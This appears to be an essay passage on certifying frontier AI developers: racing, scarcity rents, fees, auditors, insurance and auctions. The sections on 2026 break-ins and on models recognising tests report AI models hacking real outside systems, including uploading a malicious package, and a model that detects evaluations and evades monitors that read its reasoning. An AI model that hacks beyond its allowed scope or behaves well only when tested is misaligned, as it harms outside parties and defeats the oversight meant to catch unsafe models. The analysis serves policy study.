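Even if extra developers make a race more dangerous, excluding some of them may be a poor way to slow it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative numbers for the alternatives. Its model covers the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing the best human scientists in every field. Following a scenario by the AI Futures Project, it assumes that three labs going at full speed would get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

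| Situation in Gan's model | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Four labs racing | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 75% |
| Three labs, of which one slows down alone | 57% |
| Two labs racing | 53% |
| Three labs under a common rule that may delay them by at most a year | 47% |
| Three labs under a common rule with no limit on delay | 6% |

Each of the three labs in the model races because it gains the whole benefit of getting ahead but counts only a third of the danger it adds. Removing one lab reduces both problems a little. A common limit on the computing power labs may use for research eliminates both, as long as nobody cheats. Even a limit that can delay the labs by at most a year does slightly better than removing one lab.

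These figures are not forecasts, and reaching 6% requires the labs to take 69 months instead of 18, a delay few governments could enforce. Gan also ran the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe for three racing labs, and a common rule lowered it to 3.8%, so the advantage of a common rule does not depend on starting from 75%.

Gan's model also gives a reason to doubt how much a safety certificate alone could do. When Gan raised the share of computing power that every lab devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs also put more into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe fell only to 54%. A strict certificate might similarly reduce the danger by less than expected if developers respond by moving faster. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in September 2026, commits them to internal controls and outside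 audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI.

Having only two developers wouldn't guarantee caution. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms, which both race when the danger is low. At intermediate levels of danger, they may either race or hold back together. Faster progress in safety research makes holding back easier to sustain.

A shortage of reviews could make the race worse. In the subscription example, a developer that applies a week late loses about $3 million in profit if certification is prompt. If the certifier can do only three reviews a year, a developer that applies a week after the third loses a full year of sales, which earn each of the other three $215 million. This gives developers a strong reason to cut a week of safety work. Choi and colleagues found that an advantage for the first seller encourages premature release, and suggested reducing that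 advantage. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which tested human participants, points to the same danger for whoever is last in the queue.

The fourth developer also stays in the race if it fails to get a review. It may not sell its model, but it can keep training the next one.

### Having something to lose

American banks had insured deposits for about half a century before serious problems appeared in the early 1980s. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tried to explain why they appeared then. Deposit insurance had always given banks a reason to gamble, because the owners kept the winnings and the insurer covered the largest losses. But a bank that failed lost its charter, the licence to operate, which was valuable while competition was weak. Keeley's hypothesis was that growing competition made charters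 less valuable, so banks took more risk. Keeley tested this in the working-paper version, using data from 1970 to 1986 for 85 large banking companies.

When an AI developer could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe, its owners keep the profits from taking a risk while other people bear most of the possible loss. Deposit insurance puts the owners of banks in a similar position.

In the subscription example, each of three certified developers makes $215 million a year. If approval lasts indefinitely and investors want a 10% return, each approval is worth $2,150 million. With four developers, each makes $134 million a year and each approval is worth $1,340 million. Suppose a developer can save $100 million by cutting corners on safety, but doing so makes it more likely to lose its approval.

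| Added chance of losing approval | Expected loss with three developers ($ million) | Expected loss with four developers ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 86 | 54 |
| 6% | 129 | 80 |
| 8% | 172 | 107 |

At a 6% detection rate, cutting corners pays with four developers but not with three, so the rent keeps the smaller group careful. At 8%, it doesn't pay with three or four, so a certifier that caught more violations could admit the fourth developer and still keep all four careful. Keeping the fourth out costs society $30.5 million a year, and customers lose much more than that. Extra enforcement is therefore the cheaper way to make developers careful unless it costs more than $30.5 million a year.

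An expensive rule can undo some of its own benefit. In *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz found that making banks hold more capital discourages gambling by putting more of the owners' money at risk, but also lowers the bank's profits and so gives the owners less reason to protect its charter. They proposed also limiting the interest banks may pay depositors, to keep competition from eroding profits. In the subscription example, if certification cost each of three developers another $50 million a year, the approval would be worth $1,650 million. A 6% chance of losing it would then cost an expected $99 million, and cutting corners would be barely profitable.

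The evidence from banks is mixed. In the model of *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking*, banks with thinner profits can choose safer loans because they are closer to failure. Competition still makes these banks less stable overall, since they have less profit to absorb losses. Gorton et al. attribute the risks American banks took in the 1980s more to managers whom shareholders could not easily remove than to the temptation created by deposit insurance. If that is also true of AI companies, a valuable approval will do little to restrain a chief executive who controls the company and cares more about being first than about the share price.

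The example also assumes that an approval lasts. If it covered one model that sold for a year, a 6% chance of losing it would cost a developer only about $13 million. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains why drug companies behave well anyway. They earn the most from their newest drugs, so they need the regulator's trust for the next application. A frontier developer would need that trust even more often. Misbehaving would risk the profit it hopes to make on future models, whether or not the certifier keeps competitors waiting.

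Finally, the rent is small compared with the worst harm. Limiting the market to three developers raises what each has to lose by $810 million. That may discourage a shortcut worth $100 million, but it barely changes the incentives of a developer whose model could do $100 billion of damage.

### Rare disasters and studies of everyday trades

The studies of occupational licensing did not measure catastrophic harm, and counting disasters would not have helped much because they are too rare. If an industry has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there is an 82% chance that twenty years will pass without one. If licensing halved the annual risk, that chance would rise to 90%, so twenty years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that licensing had worked.

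Even a small reduction in such a danger can be worth a great deal. If the fourth developer's model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 billion of damage in a year, the expected harm would be $100 million, more than three times what that developer adds to total welfare in the subscription example.

Although this reasoning explains why the studies are inconclusive, it does not show that licensing prevents disasters. It could also justify almost any restriction, because someone can always imagine a bigger disaster. Carpenter and Ezell warn regulators against choosing the most restrictive response merely because someone can describe the end of the world. They add that a fair assessment would include what people would do to limit the damage. The one-in-a-thousand figure also has to measure how much exclusion reduces the danger. If three equally dangerous models are already on sale,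 or if attackers can download one, keeping a fourth out reduces the danger by much less.

Drug regulators can quantify many of the risks they worry about. For example, researchers have measured how often drugs damage the liver. AI evaluators have no comparable record for catastrophes, so they look for warning signs in tests and in accidents that could have been worse. Several such accidents happened in 2026.

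### The break-ins of 2026

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) described four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

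Other leading developers had similar accidents. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) reported that Meta had confirmed one of its models entered a real company's systems. The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) reported that Gemini had done the same.

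These four companies would have been among the first to get certified or trusted status under almost any scheme, and the White House previewed its framework to all of them. Keeping newcomers off the market would have prevented none of the break-ins. This shows that a company's size and reputation are poor substitutes for checking its practices. It doesn't show that newcomers are safer, because the four companies run many tests and disclosed what went wrong, while a smaller developer might not have noticed.

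The break-ins also happened during testing, so a rule about selling models would not have stopped them. A certifier that demanded more tests of hacking ability could cause more accidents if developers ran the tests carelessly. Mark and Scher suggest borrowing from nuclear regulation, which requires separate permission to build and to operate a reactor, as well as features that prevent accidents. For AI, they mention keeping dangerous systems physically disconnected from outside networks, a kind of standard that protects the public before anyone applies to sell a model.

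Approval requirements may also not cover the models that attackers use. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

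Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), foresaw this problem in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), where he compared unlicensed AI to pirate radio. The FCC once shut down a pirate station that consisted of a laptop and an ordinary transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. An unlicensed AI model is harder to find because its user doesn't have to broadcast anything.

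Open-weight models weaken the case for requiring approval but don't eliminate it. The best ones are a few months behind the best closed models, so blocking a dangerous closed model can still give hospitals and banks those months to repair their systems. The delay helps most when a new model can do something that no downloadable model can.

### When a model recognises the test

A demanding standard protects the public only if unsafe models fail the tests. Carpenter and Ezell warned in 2024 that training might teach advanced models to behave well during tests and differently afterwards. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), found that the model showed more signs of knowing when someone was evaluating it. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

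Suppose ten of every hundred models are dangerous, and a test catches nine of those ten and passes every safe model. One in 91 approved models is then dangerous. If half of the dangerous models detect the test and behave well during it, the test catches only four or five of the ten, and about one in 17 approved models is dangerous. Raising the pass mark would not help much, because a model that behaves well only during tests can meet the higher mark too. In the Anthropic break-ins, the opposite happened, and models mistook the real world for a test.

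Testers can also miss a danger because nobody has thought of it. Carpenter and Ezell point out that stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They suggest combining ordinary tests with methods that examine a model's internal workings, trials in more realistic settings, and records of what happens after release. Developers and other companies also modify models after approval, so some dangers will appear only then.

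These problems strengthen the case for enforcement after release. Such enforcement needs many people. American agencies, for example, employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Even long-established regulators struggle to follow up. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. It found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to study the drugs further.

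Regulators can watch developers more easily when there are few of them. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval systems may depend on having few developers, though they say there is no proof. But the number of developers a regulator can watch depends largely on how many inspectors it has, and excluding a safe developer is an expensive way to save on inspectors.

### The danger of relying on a few suppliers

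Keeping safe developers out also creates dangers. Choi and colleagues note that if finance and health care rely on a small number of AI systems, a flaw in one could disrupt many organisations at once. Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance of a severe failure each year. With one supplier, there is a 2% chance that every customer loses service. With four equal suppliers that fail independently, there is almost an 8% chance that at least a quarter of customers lose service, but the chance that all of them do is less than one in six million.

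The benefit is smaller if all four suppliers have the same flaw, which is likely when they build and train their models in similar ways. An entrant with an unusual design would then add more resilience than one that copied the leaders, but it might also be the most likely to struggle in a review built around the leaders' products.

When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June, customers could switch to other developers or to Anthropic's older models. If Anthropic had been the only approved supplier and the order had covered everything it sold, hospitals and banks would have had no approved replacement. Officials would have found it much harder to give the order, even if the danger had been clear.

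This problem undermines the idea that rent makes developers careful. A developer fears losing its approval only if it believes the certifier would revoke it. Suppose customers depend so heavily on three developers that cutting corners raises the chance of losing approval by only 4 percentage points instead of 6. The expected loss is then $86 million, less than the $100 million that cutting corners saves. A market with a fourth developer and an increase of 8 points would be safer, and customers would pay less.

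Wheeler saw something similar at the FCC. The government attached public duties to broadcast licences, but the industry gradually got those duties weakened or removed. In his account, licences gave their holders economic power, which became political power that they used to protect themselves.

### When danger justifies fewer developers

The FCC limits the number of radio stations because two stations on the same frequency drown each other out. It also certifies products that emit radio signals, such as the Tickle Me Elmo doll, but it has no reason to limit how many toymakers may pass. A safety case for limiting the number of AI developers needs to show a similar interaction to the one between radio stations, where one developer's presence makes the others more dangerous.

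The arguments about unpayable harm and rare disasters concern what a particular model might do, so they support a strict standard and strong enforcement for every developer, however many there are. Only the arguments about racing and about having something to lose support having fewer developers, and both become weaker if governments can hold every developer to a common rule and catch those who break it.

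If governments can't do that, limiting the number of developers might be the best protection left. The limit would have to restrict who may train the most capable models and select developers for their caution. A shortage of reviewers does neither, because it favors whoever applied first and leaves everyone else free to keep building models.

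## How to certify strictly without keeping approvals scarce

### Fees that grow with the number of applications

A certifier with a fixed budget can review only so many models, however many developers apply. If it charges each applicant the cost of a review and keeps the fees, it can pay for the reviewers each application needs. Incumbents then can't keep reviews scarce by persuading Congress to hold down the certifier's budget. But if the fees go to the Treasury, Congress still determines the number of reviews through the budget it sets.

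Fees from drug makers helped the FDA hire more reviewers and review drugs faster, although generic drug makers paid for years before the added staff cleared the backlog of generic applications. No government has tried using such fees to speed up AI certification.

Fees that cover only the average workload will still leave a queue, because applications arrive unevenly. Suppose a review team costs $120 million a year and takes exactly one month to review each model. If the team were always busy, each review would cost $10 million, the price of certification in the subscription example. The table shows what happens if developers apply at random times.

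| Share of the year the team is busy | Average wait before a review starts | Cost per review ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 weeks | 20 |
| 80% | 2 months | 12.5 |
| 95% | 9.5 months | 10.5 |

The waits would be longer if developers finished their models at about the same time, as they tend to. So a certifier that looks efficient because its staff are always busy may be causing long delays.

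Creating spare capacity by cutting the team's workload from 80% to 50% adds $7.5 million to the cost of each review and saves a month and a half of waiting. That time is worth $18 million to the fourth developer and about $17 million to customers, but the three incumbents lose about $30 million. The net gain of $5 million is less than the extra reviewers cost. Paying for that much spare capacity makes sense if customers' gains count for more than developers' profits, or if the same reviewers also speed up reviews of the incumbents' new models.

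Thomas proposes a charge on computing suppliers, which would avoid making small developers pay the same fees as large ones. The law would set upper and lower limits on the charge as a share of computing spending, and the charge would also cover foreign and open-weight models running in American data centres. But the certifier's funding would grow with the use of computing power, not with the number of applications. If developers released twice as many models using the same amount of computing, the certifier would have twice the work and no additional funding.

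### What happens when the certifier misses a deadline

A law that sets a review deadline must specify whether the developer may sell its model if the certifier misses the deadline (release by default) or must keep waiting (refusal by default).

If a certifier is understaffed, refusing models by default benefits incumbents, because new rivals have to wait. Releasing models by default benefits developers whose models might fail a review, because those models may reach the market without one. OpenAI's proposal has this second weakness. Khan also points out that it relies on private assessors who mostly don't exist yet. She suggests the government might do the work faster and more independently, since there are only about five frontier labs to assess.

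Whether a late review should lead to release or refusal by default depends on how much harm an unreviewed model could do. Suppose a review is running a month late and one model in ten is dangerous. In the subscription example, keeping the fourth developer out for that month costs society about $3.4 million, so refusal is better if a dangerous model would do more than about $34 million of harm during the month. This assumes the developer could withdraw the model after the review. Releasing an open-weight model by default would be much riskier because it couldn't be fully withdrawn.

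A law could use both defaults, keeping a model off the market until reviewers had checked for the worst dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but allowing a limited release if only the less serious checks were late. For appeals, the Cato Institute similarly suggests that Congress set fixed deadlines for agency review and decide in advance whether a developer could release its model under temporary safeguards in the meantime.

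Disputed evidence suggests that drugs approved just before a deadline have more safety problems, which is a reason to allow one short extension when reviewers find something worrying. If the certifier is late, sending the application to reviewers elsewhere would help the developer more than a refund of the fee, which would take money from a certifier that already has too few staff.

### Competing certifiers

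If there are several certifiers, a developer facing a long wait at one can apply to another. Competition also gives certifiers a reason to work faster and charge less. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), proposes a network of private auditors for frontier developers.

If there are several certifiers, developers may look for the one most likely to pass them. Suppose each certifier wrongly passes one dangerous model in ten, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that could apply to five of them in turn would have a 41% chance of getting a dangerous model approved. A shared register of applications would help if a refused developer had to fix the problem before applying elsewhere, but it wouldn't stop a developer from choosing a lenient certifier first.

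Credit ratings offer some evidence that certifiers respond to this pressure. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a study that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

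Careful certifiers can also lose business to careless ones. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that rules for AI auditors would protect those who do the work properly from being undercut. Its writer works for an audit firm that might benefit from such rules, but the concern is reasonable. A developer buying an audit may see its quality and still prefer a bad one, unlike the buyers in Akerlof's used-car market, who want quality but can't see it.

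A government can revoke a lenient certifier's licence only if officials can tell that the certifier is lenient. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Gabriel Weil, a law professor and fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, argues that this defeats much of the purpose of using private certifiers, because a government with enough expertise to judge them would have less need of them. That goes a little too far, since checking a sample of certifiers' work takes fewer experts than reviewing every model. An experiment in India tried such checks on auditors and also changed who chose and paid them.

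### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories likely to cause heavy pollution to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its pollution. The rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

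But factories paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Working with the state's pollution regulator, they took all 473 factories in two regions that were subject to this kind of audit and randomly chose about half for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

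- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

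Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also checked some factories still audited under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had reported 73% of the factories as just below the limit, where a report was unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

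The new system reduced these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some false reporting continued under the new system, with auditors placing 39% of factories just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' measurements.

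About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes this as a 28% cut. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution could have been due to chance. The estimate also depends heavily on a few very dirty factories. Limiting the influence of the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

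The dirtiest factories made most of the pollution cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close a factory or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases when pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. Honest audits changed factories' behavior when bad results had serious consequences. An AI developer would have less reason to respond to an audit if it were allowed to ignore the auditor's recommendations, as it would be under the draft Great American AI Act.

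Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. They tested the four parts together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. Pollution readings under the new system jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which hints that the bonus mattered. In 2015 Gujarat introduced software that randomly assigns auditors throughout the state, with factories paying a fixed price.

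### Assigning AI auditors

The six companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The accord continues American self-regulation (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble Gujarat's old system.

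Several proposals would make auditors more independent of developers. Anthropic's framework includes random assignment of auditors as an option. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, assign them to developers and pay for audits with fees from companies that opt in. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* also favours a common fund, open only to assessors with good security and a record of finding flaws in models.

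Assigning auditors to providers would make audits more honest. It would also help newcomers, because incumbents could no longer book the best auditors in advance. Paying enough might also attract more auditors. In Gujarat, auditors offered to do more audits under the new system than there were factories to audit.

However, Gujarat had 42 audit firms to choose from in the first year, while only a handful of organisations have deep access to frontier models. If there are only two qualified auditors, assigning them at random gives them little independence. An auditor also needs time to learn how an AI developer works, so assignments might have to last several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complicated audits such as those of company accounts.

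The hardest part to copy is checking the auditors' accuracy. A second engineer can remeasure a factory's waste water, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes how hard it is to design AI tests that measure what assessors want to know. Two auditors using the same bad test would agree and both be wrong. The certifier could instead hide a dangerous ability in a model, give the model to auditors, and see who finds it. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper that recommends a similar method. This test would show which auditors were careless, but not whether they could find dangers that nobody had thought of.

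### Making insurers check the models

Weil would replace auditors chosen by developers with compulsory insurance against harm to other people. A developer's insurer would examine the developer, set a price and keep monitoring it, because the insurer would have to pay for any harm covered. An insurer would lose money on claims if it charged too little and lose customers if it charged too much. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, without having to judge AI models itself.

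He gives the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers backed in 1894 because electrical fires were costing them money. American car insurers similarly pay for crash tests. Insurers have also covered new technologies, including satellites and nuclear reactors, before they had records of losses.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* is less hopeful, arguing that insurers can't see which models customers use or whether their safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature, and insurers never developed a good way to check customers' security. Weil answers that insurers could charge more when they are unsure, which would reward developers for being open.

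Compulsory insurance could be unfair to newcomers. If an insurer expected $10 million of claims from either of two developers, it might charge $12 million to the one it knew and $20 million to the other. Weil says that a developer that can't afford its premium should slow down or change course. This is right when the premium reflects danger, but a safe newcomer might be unable to afford a premium that is high because the insurer knows little about it. If no insurer offered enough cover, compulsory insurance would keep out safe and unsafe developers alike, just as a shortage of reviewers does.

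His policies would cover a developer's whole business for a year. Only large changes, such as training a new frontier model, would lead to a fresh assessment, so ordinary updates would not have to wait. This would shorten the queue, though it would give incumbents some of the advantages of firm-level approval.

Insurance does least to prevent the worst disasters, because bankruptcy limits an insurer's losses just as it limits a developer's. Weil accepts this, and would keep public oversight of such risks, make insurers publish their assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He also suggests making every frontier developer pay part of the cost of a catastrophe caused by any of them. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this would encourage developers to watch one another and share safety technology. They might also insure each other, as many large American law firms do. But if newcomers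 could get compulsory cover only from a group owned by incumbents, the incumbents would decide who could enter the market.

### Keeping incumbents away from the entry rules

Incumbents can also restrict entry by influencing who needs approval. Thomas would let the government supervisor set the threshold, starting with models trained using at least 10²⁶ operations. The supervisor could also include a newcomer that had clearly organised itself to avoid the rules. Thomas wants the rules to cover start-ups building frontier models, because an exemption would save them money but leave them without a vote.

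Thomas's plan for choosing independent board members could let incumbents block candidates, because each candidate would need majority support from both the independent members and those elected by the industry. He wants people whom companies respect, but the industry's members could reject every candidate they thought too strict or too friendly to newcomers. Letting the government supervisor settle a deadlock would reduce that power.

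If the certifier makes its test stricter, models already on sale should have to pass the new version by a fixed date rather than being grandfathered. Incumbents would then have a reason to ask only for tests they think are worthwhile. But retesting takes reviewers away from new applications. To limit this, the certifier could start with the tests that changed, retest the most widely used models first, and charge for the work so that it can hire more staff.

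Penalties for baseless objections would help only if the certifier kept working while it considered an objection. In the earlier example, an incumbent spends $500,000 on an objection with a one-in-ten chance of causing a month's delay, for an expected profit of $175,000. If the certifier penalized half of all baseless objections, any fine above $350,000 would make them unprofitable. If every objection automatically stopped the review for a month, the fine would have to exceed $12.5 million.

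The FDA found it hard to prove that a company objected only to cause delay. It is easier to check whether the objector hid evidence or knew that its own model had the same flaw. A critic who was honestly mistaken should pay nothing.

Finally, the certifier should publish how long applicants wait and how often it refuses them, with separate figures for incumbents and newcomers. These figures would make favouritism easier to spot and would show Congress when the certifier needed more reviewers. The certifier should measure each wait from the day the developer first applies, because otherwise it could hide delays by calling applications incomplete. A longer wait for newcomers wouldn't prove favouritism, as Carpenter's model shows, so the certifier should also publish the reasons for each delay.

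### One private regulator or several

Google, Hassabis and Thomas want a single industry body modelled on FINRA. The Cato Institute would divide the work among several private bodies, each supervised by an existing agency. One would test for cyber risks under the government's cybersecurity agency, and another for biological risks under the health department. CAISI would decide which models needed testing and set a minimum standard for all the bodies.

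Cato's main worry is that a single body would become slow. The Securities and Exchange Commission at first left most regulation of brokers to the industry, but Congress gave the commission much more control in 1975. Courts may now extend that control. A federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a broker through a fast procedure until the commission had reviewed the decision. A private AI body that could keep a model off the market would probably also need government review, which would take time.

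Cato wants private bodies to do the testing and public agencies to make or promptly review any decision to block a model. Experts could update tests quickly, while developers would get a fair hearing on decisions that could ruin them. A company that made a model for one purpose could also avoid tests irrelevant to that purpose.

But frontier models can do many things, so they might need approval from every certification body. If there were three bodies and each independently met its deadline 90% of the time, all three would do so only 73% of the time. A shortage of biologists could hold up a model that had already passed its cyber tests. Developers might also present their models so that they fall under the most lenient body, as Cato acknowledges.

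Frontier models would be better handled through one application, with one deadline and one agency responsible for the result, while specialised bodies test in parallel. Cato's full separation suits narrower models better.

### Selling approvals when their number is limited

A government may have to limit approvals, for example while it trains more reviewers. If it gives them away, the developers that get them keep the scarcity rent. An auction would collect the rent for the public. Only developers whose models had passed the same safety test should be able to bid, because the developer that can pay the most isn't necessarily careful.

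Suppose the government auctions lasting approvals in the subscription example and investors want a 10% return.

| Number of approvals sold | Most a developer would pay for each ($ million) | Government revenue ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,900 | 8,900 |
| 2 | 3,900 | 7,800 |
| 3 | 2,150 | 6,450 |
| 4 | 1,340 | 5,360 |

A developer that paid $2,150 million for one of three approvals would earn only a normal return. But the buyers would be in Tullock's trap from the first day, and would fight a fourth approval because it would reduce the value of each of the first three by $810 million. They could also complain that the government had sold them a place in a market of three and then changed the terms.

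An auction would give the government a reason to keep approvals scarce too, because it would raise the most money by selling only one. Competitive bidding for three approvals would take the scarcity rent and also the $134 million a year that each of four developers would earn without a limit, leaving less reward for developing good models.

An annual charge could avoid most of these problems. With three approved developers, the government could charge each $81 million a year, and drop the charge when it approved a fourth. Each incumbent would keep $134 million either way, so it would have no financial reason to oppose the fourth approval. But officials would have to estimate the rent. Incumbents would still want to block entry if the charge were too low, and if it were too high, they would want more competitors but might leave the market.

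If the government auctioned approvals for one year at a time, officials wouldn't have to estimate what an approval is worth, and buyers would have at most a year's extra profit to defend. Unused approvals should go back to the government so that incumbents couldn't buy them just to keep them from competitors. The proceeds shouldn't go to the certifier, because it would then lose money by ending the shortage.

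### One developer under two schemes

Suppose the fourth developer in the subscription example has just finished a safe model. The model will earn $12 million for each month it is on sale, but better models will replace it in a year. The safety test is the same under both schemes and takes a month.

Under the first scheme, a fixed budget pays for one review at a time. Incumbents control the certifier's board, which puts six updates of their approved models ahead of a newcomer's model. An incumbent then objects to the newcomer's model, and the board stops its review for a month. Under the second scheme, fees pay for enough reviewers that some of their time stays free. An independent office assigns the auditor, and the review continues while someone examines the objection.

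| | Fixed capacity, incumbents on the board | Fee-funded capacity, assigned auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of certification | $10 million | $20 million |
| Wait before the review | 6 months | 2 weeks |
| Safety test | 1 month | 1 month |
| Delay from the objection | 1 month | None |
| Time left to sell the model | 4 months | 10.5 months |
| Profit after certification | $38 million | $106 million |
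| Who can delay the developer | Congress, the board and any incumbent that objects | Reviewers or the supervising agency, if they find evidence of danger |

The developer pays twice as much under the second scheme but makes $68 million more. Customers gain about $76 million because the model arrives earlier, and each incumbent loses about $44 million, before counting its own higher fee. Both schemes use the same test, which would have been just as likely to catch a dangerous model under either.

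The small developer from the earlier example, which makes $16 million a year before certification, would lose money under both schemes. With four developers, the second scheme collects $80 million in fees. If it raised the same amount by charging each developer a percentage of revenue, the small developer would pay about $7 million instead of $20 million and could enter at a profit.

The second scheme also depends on hiring reviewers before raising the fee. If the certifier doubled its fee while the six-month queue remained, the fourth developer would make $40 million, hardly more than under the first scheme.
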